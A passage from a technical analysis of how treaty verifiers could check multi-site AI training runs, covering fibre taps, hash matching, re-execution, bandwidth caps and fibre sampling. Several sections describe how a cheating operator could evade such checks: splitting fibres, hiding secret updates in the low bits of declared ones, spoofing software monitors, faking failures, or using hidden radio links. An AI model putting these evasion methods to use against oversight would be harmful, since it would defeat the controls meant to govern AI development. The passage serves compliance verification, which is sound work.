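Guards can inspect every cable inside a site's fence, but a link to another site runs beyond it. A tap at the fence can show what data left but not where it ended up. A single site has a similar problem only with its ordinary internet connection, where the verifier already assumes that anyone might receive the data. In multi-site training, the verifier may want to treat traffic between sites as internal, even though it passes through unguarded places.

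Copying data from an optical fibre is easy. A splitter will do it, and even bending the fibre can let some light escape. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that British and American intelligence agencies copied traffic between the data centres of Yahoo and Google. Those agencies had to hide from the companies, whereas a cheating prover would be copying its own traffic on a line it owned or rented.

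A longer line is harder to guard because it needs more intermediate stations to strengthen the signal, and each station would be a convenient place to copy it. Cankaya gives the reach of long-distance optics as 40 to 120 kilometres or more, so a 1,000-kilometre line like the one in Nvidia's test might need between 8 and 24 stations.

Measuring the light would not reliably expose a splitter. Diverting 5% of the light weakens the signal by about 0.2 decibels, but received power varies by several decibels across links of the same type, according to figures from Meta that Cankaya cites. The verifier might notice a sudden drop on one link, but not if the prover installed the splitter before monitoring began or used an amplifier to make up the loss.

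If nobody monitors the far end of a link, the record from the near end is little help in identifying which sites are taking part in the run. The updates sent out could be going to one declared site or to ten undeclared ones, and the updates coming back could include work from all of them.

A verifier that monitors both ends of a link can compare the two sites' records and detect data that someone has removed, replaced or altered on the way. An undeclared computer between the sites therefore cannot add its own contribution to the run without being detected. The comparison does not reveal copying, which leaves both records unchanged. How much a copy matters depends on the agreement and on what the traffic contains.

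If an agreement limits the total computation used for training, a copy of honest updates does little harm. Anyone who had the starting weights and received every combined update could reproduce the trained model with simple arithmetic, but the operator already owns that model and the declared run already counts towards the limit. The copy matters much more if the agreement restricts where a model may run or requires it to stay inside monitored sites, because an undeclared site could use the model or continue training it without having done any of the original training.

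Copying is more serious when the declared updates also carry hidden data. An operator could run a secret job at a monitored site, hide the results in the last bits of declared updates and collect them from a splitter along the route. The far site's gateway would detect nothing unusual because it would receive exactly what the near site sent. If re-execution reproduced every bit of the update, a copy would contain nothing undeclared.

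Even if the line were perfectly secure, the two monitored sites could use the hidden capacity to coordinate. With one free bit per parameter, each declared update has room for four complete updates to a secret model of the same size, if those are compressed as much as Covenant-72B's. The sites could therefore train the secret model together without sending any undeclared packets. They would still need computing time that their declared work did not account for, so the verifier would have to look for that time inside the sites.

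Encryption could protect the line, but only if the operator doesn't control all the keys. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator keeps the keys, so it could read a copy taken from its own fibre. A second layer of encryption could prevent this. The prover would encrypt the data first, a device belonging to the verifier would encrypt it again, and matching devices at the other site would undo both layers. Neither party could then read a copy alone. Both ends would need guarded verifier equipment fast enough for the link, which is manageable at 4.3 gigabits per second but much harder at 43 terabits. For buildings a few hundred metres apart, guarding the cable might be easier.

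## Re-running one site's share of a joint training run

Premise 3, that the verifier can re-execute the declared work, is especially important when sites exchange updates, because exact re-execution would rule out hidden messages in those updates. One site's share of a run is small enough to re-run, but its results depend partly on what other sites sent.

### What the verifier needs

To re-run a segment of site A's training, the checking facility needs

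- what any single-site re-run needs: a full checkpoint, the data in order, and details of the chips, the software and the order of addition;
- anything that the outer optimiser or the compression method carries over from earlier rounds;
- the settings, such as batch size and learning rate, including any changes during the run;
- every update received from other sites, the order in which A combined them and the step at which A applied the result.

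Only the last item comes from other sites. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) lists much of the rest as records that a trainer should commit to during the run.

In Covenant-72B, the unsent changes that contributors carried over shrank by only 5% per round. A change that goes unsent for 13 rounds still has about half its weight, so a false entry among the stored changes could affect updates long afterwards. A re-run would also have to reproduce the changes made to the settings during training, or its results would not match. Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps because fewer contributors had joined than they needed, and later cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled.

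If the sites pass gradients around a ring, the verifier also needs a site's incoming traffic to interpret its outgoing traffic, because much of what the site sends is a running total that already includes other sites' gradients.

### A false update that replays perfectly

Suppose that sites A and B train a model together with DiLoCo. The following steps track one parameter through two rounds, with an outer step size of 1 and no momentum:

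1. Both sites start round 1 at 1.00. A's training moves the parameter to 0.90, so A sends a change of 0.10.
2. B's declared training would move it to 0.94, a change of 0.06. B sends 0.20 instead.
3. Both sites average the changes, which gives 0.15, and start round 2 at 0.85. If B had been honest, they would have started at 0.92.
4. In round 2, A's training moves the parameter from 0.85 to 0.80, so A sends 0.05.

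The verifier then re-runs both of A's rounds:

| | A's record | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Update A sent in round 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Update A received from B | 0.20 | taken from the record |
| A's starting value in round 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Update A sent in round 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Everything matches, because A responded correctly to what it received. Comparing the two sites' gateway records would not help either, since B did send 0.20. Only a re-run of B's first round would produce 0.06 and expose the false update.

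B could have arrived at 0.20 by training on forbidden data, or by averaging in the work of ten undeclared sites. The update would be the same size in bytes either way. If B recorded the undeclared sites' work as updates received from a third site, B's record would still replay perfectly. An audit of one site therefore cannot show how much computing went into the model, unless the verifier can trace every incoming update to a site it can also audit.

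Checks on inference have the same limitation, but it matters less there. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes testing whether a permitted computation on the measured inputs predicts a randomly chosen output. The test takes the inputs as given, which is reasonable for a prompt because the site does nearly all the work after the prompt arrives. But an update from another site is itself a product of training, and producing it might have taken that whole site more than an hour.

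### The round as a unit of audit

A large H does make each site's work easier to separate from the rest. Between exchanges, A trains using only its own data, so the verifier can re-run the whole round without anything further from B and compare the result with the update that crossed A's boundary.

Synchronous training has no such natural break. To re-run 500 consecutive steps of the 671-billion-parameter example at site A, the facility would need B's gradient for every step, a total of 671 terabytes. With H = 500, it would need only one 1.3-terabyte update for the same period. The verifier could instead re-run individual synchronous steps, since A's gradient at each step depends only on the current weights and A's data, but it would need the exact weights for each chosen step. Saving a full 8-terabyte checkpoint every 10 seconds would take more than 6 exabytes over 90 days. The facility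 could also rebuild the weights by applying archived gradients to an older checkpoint, which takes little computing but requires the large archive described earlier.

With streaming methods, fragments of the model arrive throughout a round instead of all at once between rounds. A round's fragments add up to only one copy of the model, so the volume remains manageable, but the facility has to insert each fragment at the right step.

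### What a round costs to check

Re-running a long round takes a lot of computing. The table continues the same example, with 10,000 GPUs at each site, 10-second steps and a checking facility with 256 equally fast GPUs. The storage figures cover one site over 90 days, at the drive prices used earlier.

| Steps between checkpoints | Time to re-run one segment | Time to re-run 300 segments | Checkpoint storage |
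|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (a whole round) | 2.3 days | 680 days | 13 petabytes (€220,000) |
| 50 | 5.4 hours | 68 days | 125 petabytes (€2.2 million) |
| 10 | 65 minutes | 14 days | 626 petabytes (€11 million) |

To save storage, the operator could keep only the checkpoint from the start of each round, along with hashes of the intermediate ones. It would recreate an intermediate checkpoint when the verifier asked, which would take the site's own GPUs up to 83 minutes. Answering 300 challenges this way would occupy the whole site for up to 17 days.

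Re-running a shorter segment also proves less about each update. If the facility re-runs only the last 10 steps of a round, it can confirm that the update follows from the last checkpoint, but that checkpoint could be false.

Re-running a participant's share takes much less computation when each participant is small. A contributor to Covenant-72B typically used eight B200 GPUs for 20 minutes per round. The run's 1.1 trillion tokens amount to about 93,000 such contributions. A checker with one eight-GPU machine could re-run 300 of them in about four days, and would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false contribution if 1% were false. For this to work, the contributors would have had to save their optimiser states and unsent changes, and their machines would have had to compute reproducibly.

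Hardware faults are another reason to prefer short segments. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A 500-step round at the example site uses about 13,900 GPU-hours. If faults are independent and each one changes the result, between 13% and 75% of honest rounds would fail an exact replay. For 10-step segments, 0.3% to 3% would fail, so 300 checks of an honest site would still produce about one to eight mismatches.

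A single wrong number caused by a random fault looks the same as deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that statistical tests might separate random faults from a pattern of cheating, but nobody has yet developed a reliable test. But in a joint run, a fault at B does not make A's record fail, because A's re-run uses the update that B actually sent. The mismatch appears only in B's re-run.

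### Late updates, dropped sites and mixed chips

Asynchronous training adds another source of variation. In Decoupled DiLoCo, network delays and failures affect which learners' work the syncer combines and the step at which each learner applies a returned fragment. Two runs with the same data and rounding could therefore produce different models.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a solution called an *event tape*. At every local step, each learner and the syncer record their own progress and the latest progress they have received from the others. They also log token counts, failures and recoveries. During a replay, the software follows the tape instead of the actual timing, so it reproduces the original weights bit for bit. The tape orders events by step count, so the sites do not need synchronised clocks.

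The records of progress would take up only about 650 megabytes over a million steps, assuming eight learners, one syncer and 8 bytes per counter.

Google built the tape for its own experiments, where nobody had a reason to falsify it. A treaty verifier would have to check it against the gateways' records of which fragments crossed each boundary and in what order. The verifier would also have to check token counts, because the syncer weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that falsely reports twice as many tokens over the same number of steps gets four times the weight. The verifier has to examine that learner's work to detect this, because the syncer's calculation would replay correctly with the false count.

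When a site drops out and its learner returns with a copy of another learner's state, the chain of checkpoints has a gap because the learner does not continue from its own last checkpoint. An operator could fake a failure and load a model trained elsewhere. To detect this, the verifier would have to match the copied state to a checkpoint from the learner that supplied it, and then check that learner's history.

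Mixed chip types are less of a problem if each site uses only one type. B's updates reach A as finished numbers, so the facility can re-run A's share on A's type of chip, whatever B used. The facility still needs access to every chip type in the run, or software that imitates their rounding. Google's test of mixed hardware used two generations of TPU chips, with four learners on each, and the slowest learners ran 18% slower than the fastest. The event tape can reproduce the effects of that speed difference, but it can't correct for differences in rounding between the two generations.

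If some of a site's chips fail and the rest continue with a smaller batch, the data and the order of addition change, and the record has to include these changes.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

When a re-run fails to match, the parties need to know where the difference began. The dispute procedure in *Verde* is designed for a customer who gives the same training job to two or more companies and receives different results. A referee with little computing power, who may be the customer, then settles the dispute:

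1. Each company sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which they differ.
2. The companies re-run the interval before that checkpoint and save more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this until they have isolated a single training step.
3. Each company breaks that step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and sends hashes that cover each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
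4. If the companies agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that operation.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1% but need more storage, a few terabytes for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

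This works only if honest companies get identical results, which is the purpose of *Verde*'s RepOps library. Fixing the order of addition prevents the chips from doing some of the work in parallel. The extra time, compared with standard software, was considerable:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 67% |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | T4 | 374% |
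| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 126% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100 | 312% |

These tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas large runs mostly use 16-bit numbers, which the chips process much faster. RepOps also guaranteed identical results only for jobs on a single GPU. *Verde* leaves jobs on many GPUs to future work, and a joint run would also need a fixed order of addition between sites.

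Repeating a computation on the same type of hardware adds much less overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight H100 GPUs. But when the chips split individual layers among themselves, they report that the available deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. For a treaty, stocking the checking facility with the same types of chip as the prover's would probably be cheaper than making the prover use software like RepOps.

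*Verde* also assumes that at least one of the companies is honest, in which case the referee always accepts the right answer. If all the companies submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle, and if they submit different false results, the referee accepts one of them. Under a treaty, the prover may be a government colluding with all its domestic companies, which is Cankaya's worst case. Giving the same job to two of those companies would then provide no protection.

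The checking facility could take the place of the honest company for the segments it re-runs. The prover and the facility would compare hashes to find the first operation where the hashes differed, which would help distinguish a faulty chip from a false declaration. This would not help with segments the facility never selected.

### Scoring contributors

Decentralised training projects have a related problem, because they accept work from strangers who may be lazy or malicious. The validator that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B gives each contributor its own share of the data. It then tests whether the contributor's update improves the model more on that data than on other data. If the update improves the model more on the other data, the contributor gets a negative score, which discourages copying. The software also rescales the updates so that no contributor can dominate the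 average by sending an unusually large one.

These checks measure whether an update is useful but don't re-run the training that produced it. A contributor with undeclared GPUs could pass easily, and might even score better for having done more work, though a treaty verifier would regard the same contribution as a violation.

*SENTINEL* (2026) checks volunteers who each run some of a model's layers and pass intermediate results to one another. It does this without repeating their work, so training runs about twice as fast as it would with duplication. The method begins with training on machines that the organiser controls, and the organiser keeps at least one reliable chain of machines in case volunteers leave. A treaty verifier cannot start this way, because the organiser is the party it suspects.

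*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to what a treaty needs, although its purpose is to let researchers prove how they trained a model. Its software fingerprints the weights at every step and replays randomly chosen steps during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Each fingerprint combines many weights, so a cheat cannot evade it by altering just a few.

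The practical version depends on a small, deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for a researcher competing for a place on a leaderboard, but a government could assign a team of specialists to reverse-engineer the program.

Contributors to an open project compete for rewards, and the organiser wants to catch the dishonest ones. But a state that controls every site can coordinate false updates across the sites and make sure nobody inside the run reports them.

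## Limiting bandwidth instead of reading traffic

Re-execution takes a lot of computation, and for a joint run it requires records from every site. A bandwidth limit avoids re-execution by capping how much data each group of chips can exchange with anything outside the group. The cap is high enough for prompts and answers but too low for gradients. The verifier measures only the amount of data, so the operator can encrypt the traffic.

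### From fixed sets to switchable links

Kulp and colleagues proposed the first version in 2024 under the name "fixed set". Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe a fixed set as a small number of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to network with other chips. The manufacturer builds in the restriction, so it covers only new hardware, but it still applies wherever the chips are moved. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make them less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes.

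Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chips to the network equipment so that it could work in existing data centres. They describe a physical switch with one setting for normal speeds, such as 400 gigabits per second, and another for about 1 megabit per second. Cameras and occasional inspections would confirm which setting is in use. The parties could turn the fast links back on if they later agreed that large training runs were safe, but a government that abandoned the agreement could turn them back on just as easily.

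Scher and Thiergart based the slow speed on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained largely on groups of 128 GPUs. A gradient for this model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so ordinary training with a step every 6.2 seconds needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, they scaled up a published speed of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs to a group of 128 and allowed 17 bits per token. The result is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training needs.

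They allowed for this gap to shrink by assuming that better training methods could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They then set the cap about 100 times lower, at 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second, a figure they call illustrative.

An operator might try to get around the cap by splitting the model's layers among groups and sending intermediate results across the boundary instead of gradients. In Llama 3.1 405B, the intermediate result for one token is a list of 16,384 numbers, or 33 kilobytes, whereas the token takes about 2 bytes. Without compression, a link of 125 kilobytes per second would carry the results for fewer than four tokens per second.

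*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that recommends the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, proposes removing the fast network between racks. The ordinary network that carries prompts would remain, and it would still need a bandwidth cap because it can also be fast enough for training.

### Counting traffic and fingerprinting it

The gateway from Cankaya and colleagues fingerprints everything that crosses it, so the verifier can ask months later what a particular packet contained. A bandwidth cap leaves no such record. With only a cap, for example, the verifier cannot tell which of two models a group is serving, because both produce similar amounts of text. But the verifier doesn't need access to model weights to enforce a cap, and doesn't need to re-run any computation, which rounding errors could spoil.

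Limiting bandwidth also takes simpler equipment than reading traffic. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray in a rack using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a separate attempt to fingerprint traffic with such a card. On a 400-gigabit link, the card's hashing hardware hashed only about 162 gigabits per second. An ordinary 32-core server kept up when the packets were large, but the data centre would need one on every link.

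### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server counted as one group. A small program on each server read its network counters and sent the readings to a database every 15 seconds.

For ordinary training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and then a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. For permitted work, they ran three models that produce text, images and five-second videos. To simulate cheating, they then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, synchronising the servers only once every 500 steps (H = 500).

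| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo training, H = 500 | almost none between exchanges, then peaks of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Text from Llama 2 70B | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Images from Stable Diffusion XL | peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Videos from Wan2.2 | under 1 megabyte per second, with long gaps |

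An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second separates the training in this table from the inference. Loading a model also triggers the alarm, so the table leaves out model loading. DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the servers still sent updates in bursts at 150 to 200 times the threshold, and the monitor detected them. A second alarm, triggered by more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, guards against an operator who spreads traffic out to stay under the first. At the second alarm's limit, sending the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take about 50 hours.

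The ordinary training runs were unusually easy to spot. Each server held only part of the model and fetched the missing weights from the other on every pass, so weights as well as gradients crossed the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also didn't disguise the bursts in the DiLoCo run. They call it a naive bypass attempt and leave tougher tests to later work.

### What a hard limit would do

An alarm tells the verifier that something is wrong. A hard limit slows the traffic itself, so what matters is how long training would take. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep their ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they give no such result for DiLoCo. At 2 bytes per parameter, one uncompressed update to an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, sending it takes

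16,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

An update to the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier traffic example is 1.342 terabytes and would take 15.5 days.

If each step lasts 10 seconds, 500 steps take 83 minutes. The larger model's chips would then need about 270 times as long to send an update as to compute it, and a run that should take 90 days would take 66 years. With the same step time, the smaller model's chips would need only about three times as long to send an update as to compute it. A cap that makes a large run impractical may therefore only slow a small one, and compression reduces the slowdown for both.

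The proposals disagree widely about how high the cap should be:

| Proposal | Group | Cap in each direction | Time to send 1.342 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 GPUs | 1 megabit per second | 124 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | one server (2 GPUs in the test) | 1 megabyte per second | 15.5 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GPUs | 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours |

The highest of these caps comes from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design that the company has not yet built.

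One reason for the spread is that inference has become much faster. Scher and Thiergart's calculation assumed about 310 tokens per second per GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow for up to 10,000 with DeepSeek-R1, and their estimate of 1.4 megabytes per second for a rack of 72 GPUs exceeds their own limit.

Formatting makes the problem worse. The group of 256 GPUs in Cankaya's inference example sends 96 megabytes per second, nearly all of it formatting. If it sent only the tokens, at 2 bytes each, it would send less than 1 megabyte per second. Under a tight cap, the operator would have to do this and add the formatting outside the group.

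Image generation leaves less room to cut bandwidth. In the four-GPU test, one request every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. Even if all four GPUs shared that work, a 72-GPU rack making images at the same rate per GPU could peak at about 13 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest fitting the limit to the work a group does, which requires the verifier to know something about that work.

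At Lucid Computing's cap, sending an update for the 671-billion-parameter model would take only about twice as long as computing 500 steps. The design therefore depends on two further obstacles, the first of which is memory. Each rack would have just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model. Training takes 6 to 10 times as much memory as inference, so a model ten times larger would need roughly 60 racks to hold a single copy in training.

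The second obstacle is a router that sends each incoming request to a random rack. Racks that share one copy of a model have to pass intermediate results to specific other racks, which they could not do reliably through such a router. Lucid Computing estimates that together these measures would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least hundreds of times less efficient. The estimate is calculated, not tested, and doesn't apply to models small enough to train inside one rack.

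This design also restricts honest operators. Each rack could only answer requests, so a model that searches the web or runs code would have to pass those tasks to machines outside the rack.

### Loading a permitted model

A cap low enough to block gradients also blocks loading the model, because the weights are about as large as a gradient. At 1 megabyte per second, loading the 671-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days. At Scher and Thiergart's lower cap, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days.

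Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But at 400 gigabits per second, 1.342 terabytes passes in 27 seconds, and a training update would get through as easily as a permitted model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model before releasing them. The verifier would then have to examine some content, though only when a model is loaded, and the operator would have to trust the server with the weights.

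### Training that a cap would miss

The four-GPU experiment shows that the traffic patterns differ, but a dishonest operator could fool the monitor because it runs on the prover's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also watches only the main network connection and the links inside each server, so it would miss traffic on a management network or a spare cable. A treaty would need a tamper-resistant device on every route out of each group, along with the guards and inspections that taps require. Scher and Thiergart add that a hidden radio link could bypass the cap. At 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, it would carry 500 times their limit, so they suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals.

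It is also uncertain whether commercial inference would stay within the limit. Operators often spread one copy of a model over dozens of GPUs or more, and some process prompts on one set of servers and generate answers on another. The intermediate results that pass between those servers would have to stay inside one group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested none of these arrangements, nor the experimental work that takes up much of AI companies' computing.

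Reinforcement learning is harder to classify by its traffic. Most of the chips generate answers, as they would for customers, and those answers would fit under the cap. If all the weights changed, however, the updates would not fit, because each new version of the 671-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days to reach each group.

But developers don't always change all the weights. A common method called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small *adapter*, a set of extra parameters that modifies the model. An adapter a thousandth the size of the 671-billion-parameter model would be 1.3 gigabytes and would cross the boundary in 22 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work. Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence is how much either could add to a model's abilities under a bandwidth cap.

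A cap also does not limit training that stays inside one group. At the speed per GPU assumed earlier, a group of 128 GPUs could do 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, and could match the computation used to train Covenant-72B in about three and a half months. Newer racks are considerably faster, and Cankaya's estimate of what the planned 576-GPU rack could train by itself is a serious problem for this approach. The verifier could require smaller groups, but large models run less efficiently on them.

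Regular memory wipes could help. If the verifier had each group erase everything and reload a permitted model, a hidden training run would lose its progress unless the operator could send out a checkpoint first. A full checkpoint of the 671-billion-parameter model is about 8 terabytes, which would take 93 days to send at 1 megabyte per second.

Wiping is slow, however, mainly because disks are slow to write. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that it would take about 24 hours for a system built on Nvidia's GB200, and about 43 minutes for one tray without the disks. Operators would probably have to move the disks outside the capped groups, and the verifier would still have to tolerate any training short enough to finish between wipes.

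### Caps and ordinary internet connections

A cap is meant to make large training runs hopelessly slow. Strangers did train Covenant-72B over the internet, as described earlier, but their links were much faster than the proposed caps would allow. Under the project's stated limits, contributors could upload at 110 megabits per second, about 14 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap and 110 times Scher and Thiergart's.

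A verifier can impose such a low speed in a registered data centre because it knows where the chips are and can inspect the cables. An ordinary internet connection is slow compared with the links inside a data centre, but nobody has chosen its speed to prevent training, and the owner can usually buy a faster one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore distinguish their work from a 2026 simulation study by Rahman, which considers whether regulators could exempt chips from monitoring if only internet-grade links connect them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's result does not rule out training across undeclared sites on such connections.

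### Blocking a run and verifying one

A bandwidth cap inside a registered site can prevent multi-site training, but it does not help verify a multi-site run that the agreement allows. To train the 671-billion-parameter model at two sites with H = 500, each site has to send an average of 268 megabytes per second. The verifier would have to raise a cap of 1 megabyte per second about 270-fold to let the declared run proceed.

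Once the cap was high enough for the sites to exchange permitted updates, the amount of traffic would reveal very little, because a forbidden update can be exactly as large as a permitted one. The cap could still keep the operator from exchanging more data than the declared run needs, but the verifier would have to examine the updates themselves to learn what the sites were training.

The choice therefore depends on what the agreement allows. If governments ban all large training runs, they could cap the bandwidth of every group of chips in the registered data centres and might not need re-execution at first. Lucid Computing presents its design as this kind of first phase, with network taps and re-execution to follow. If the agreement allows some training, the verifier could cap bandwidth at the sites that only serve customers and keep the more demanding checks for the few sites with permission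 to train.

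## Ways to verify a declared training run across several sites

If the operator declares every site in a training run, the verifier can check the declaration in at least six ways. These help with different premises: that all traffic passes a tap (premise 1), that the traffic is small enough to record (premise 2), that the verifier can re-execute the work (premise 3), and that anything the operator could still hide is too small to matter (premise 4).

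| Option | Premises it helps with | Main cost | What the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confine each large run to one site | 1, 2 and 4 | smaller runs, or bigger campuses | inspections and limits on links | closest to ready |
| Match hashes at both ends of each link | 1 and 3, in part | taps at every site | its own taps | parts exist, nobody has tested the whole |
| Sample the fibres at random | 2 | re-running the samples | its own recorders | parts exist, nobody has tested the whole |
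| Draw one perimeter around all the sites | 1, 2 and 4 | guarded encryption equipment at every site | its own encryption devices | an inference from existing parts |
| Let chips attest to their work | 1, and a substitute for 3 | new or modified hardware | chip designers, factories and enclosures | commercial versions exist, treaty-grade ones are years away |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 3 | 2–10% of the cost of training | mathematics and taps | a design with unsolved problems |

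### Confining a run to one site

An agreement could forbid operators from training a large model at more than one site. All gradients would then stay within that site, and the verifier would need only the checkpoints, internal taps and re-runs required to verify single-site training.

For now, the ban would have little effect on most developers. At the speed per GPU assumed earlier, a site with 200,000 GPUs can do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The ban would matter much more to a developer planning a run of 10²⁸ operations, or to a country whose chips are spread among many small sites.

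The ban should not define a site by the speed of its network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US executive order that required reports on clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Under a similar definition, two campuses that trained the 671-billion-parameter example together and synchronised every 500 steps could count as separate clusters, because their link would carry only 4.3 gigabits per second on average.

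The operator would also have to show that its other sites were not helping, for example with a bandwidth cap or the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe.

Operators still have to send finished models to the sites that serve customers. A simple quota on data would be a poor safeguard, because an allowance of ten full copies of the example model would also leave room for about 745 updates compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's. The verifier could instead require the hash of each outgoing model to match a checkpoint from the declared run. An agreement could also let an operator train at one site for a month, then move the checkpoint to another site and continue there, since only one 8-terabyte file would pass between them.

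Ansari rates physical inspections as deployable now and external limits on cluster size as near-term. Verifying the training inside the permitted site is less mature, but every other option here also requires it.

### Matching hashes at both ends

If an agreement allows multi-site training, the verifier can require every record that leaves one site for another to appear in the other site's records. The tap at site A hashes each block of outgoing data, the tap at site B hashes each block that arrives, and the verifier compares the lists:

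| What the operator does | Do the lists match? |
|---|---|
| Sends an honest update from A to B | yes |
| Adds an undeclared computer's work to an update on the way | no, the hash changes |
| Sends B an update from an undeclared site | no, a record arrives that never left a declared site |
| Sends a model from A to an undeclared site | no, a record leaves and never arrives |
| Copies an update with a splitter on the line | yes |
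| Hides a message in the last digits of an update | yes |
| Trains on forbidden data at A and sends B the result | yes |

Matching therefore shows where updates came from and that nobody changed them in transit, but not that they were computed as declared or that only declared sites received them.

Knowing where an update came from is still useful, because re-running site A's work cannot expose a false update from site B. With matched records, the verifier can pick any update that A received, trace it to B and re-run the round that produced it. This check covers every site that handles updates, including one that has no AI chips and only averages them. Averaging is simple arithmetic, so the verifier could check all of it.

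The comparison takes little storage. With 1-megabyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each site in the example would produce about 1.5 gigabytes of hashes a day if it synchronised every 500 steps, and about 740 gigabytes if it synchronised at every step. The operator has to keep the underlying traffic only if the verifier also wants to examine it.

Both taps must divide the data into identical blocks, which is hard. Network equipment adds sequence numbers and checksums that can change from one run or link to another, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the taps strip these out before hashing. They also note that NCCL, the Nvidia software that usually carries gradients between GPUs, has no stable public format for the data it sends. A changed setting can rearrange the bytes, so the verifier might be unable to tell which part of an update a block contains. They suggest modifying NCCL,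 adding a separate program that puts the data in a standard order, or having Nvidia provide an official verifiable mode.

Lost packets are a smaller problem. If A has to send a block twice, its list will contain an extra copy of a hash that B also has, and the verifier can ignore the duplicate.

For low-communication training, the most practical combination is probably to match hashes, keep all the traffic and re-run a sample of rounds. There is little traffic to store, so most of the computing resources go to re-running the rounds. This combination does not detect copies taken on the line.

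### Sampling the fibres at random

When sites synchronise at every step, storing all their traffic becomes expensive. Cankaya suggests treating each site separately and requiring the operator to be able to explain its traffic, but recording only random samples. Passive splitters would sit on all the fibres, and the operator could not predict which fibre the verifier would record, or when.

Suppose a recorder records traffic on one 400-gigabit fibre for a thousandth of a second at a time. Each sample holds up to 50 megabytes, so 3,000 samples fill at most 150 gigabytes. Each site in the example sends out about 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes, over 90 days. If 0.1% of this traffic is false, 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of catching the operator, by the same sampling formula used for inference.

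But 0.1% of an exabyte is a petabyte, enough for about 780 copies of the model. An operator could do a great deal with much less:

| What the operator sends in undeclared packets | Share of outgoing traffic | Samples for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A petabyte over 90 days | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Compressed updates for a secret model of the same size, every 500 steps | 0.0027% | 112,000 |
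| One copy of the model | 0.00013% | 2.3 million |

With 3,000 samples, the verifier would have only an 8% chance of catching the secret training run. The heavy declared traffic makes a small amount of undeclared traffic hard to find.

Sampling also doesn't reduce the computation needed for each check. To confirm that a sample contains part of an honest gradient, the checking facility has to re-run the site's share of that step, which takes 6.5 minutes with 256 GPUs. Checking 3,000 samples would take about two weeks, and checking 2.3 million would mean re-running every step of the training.

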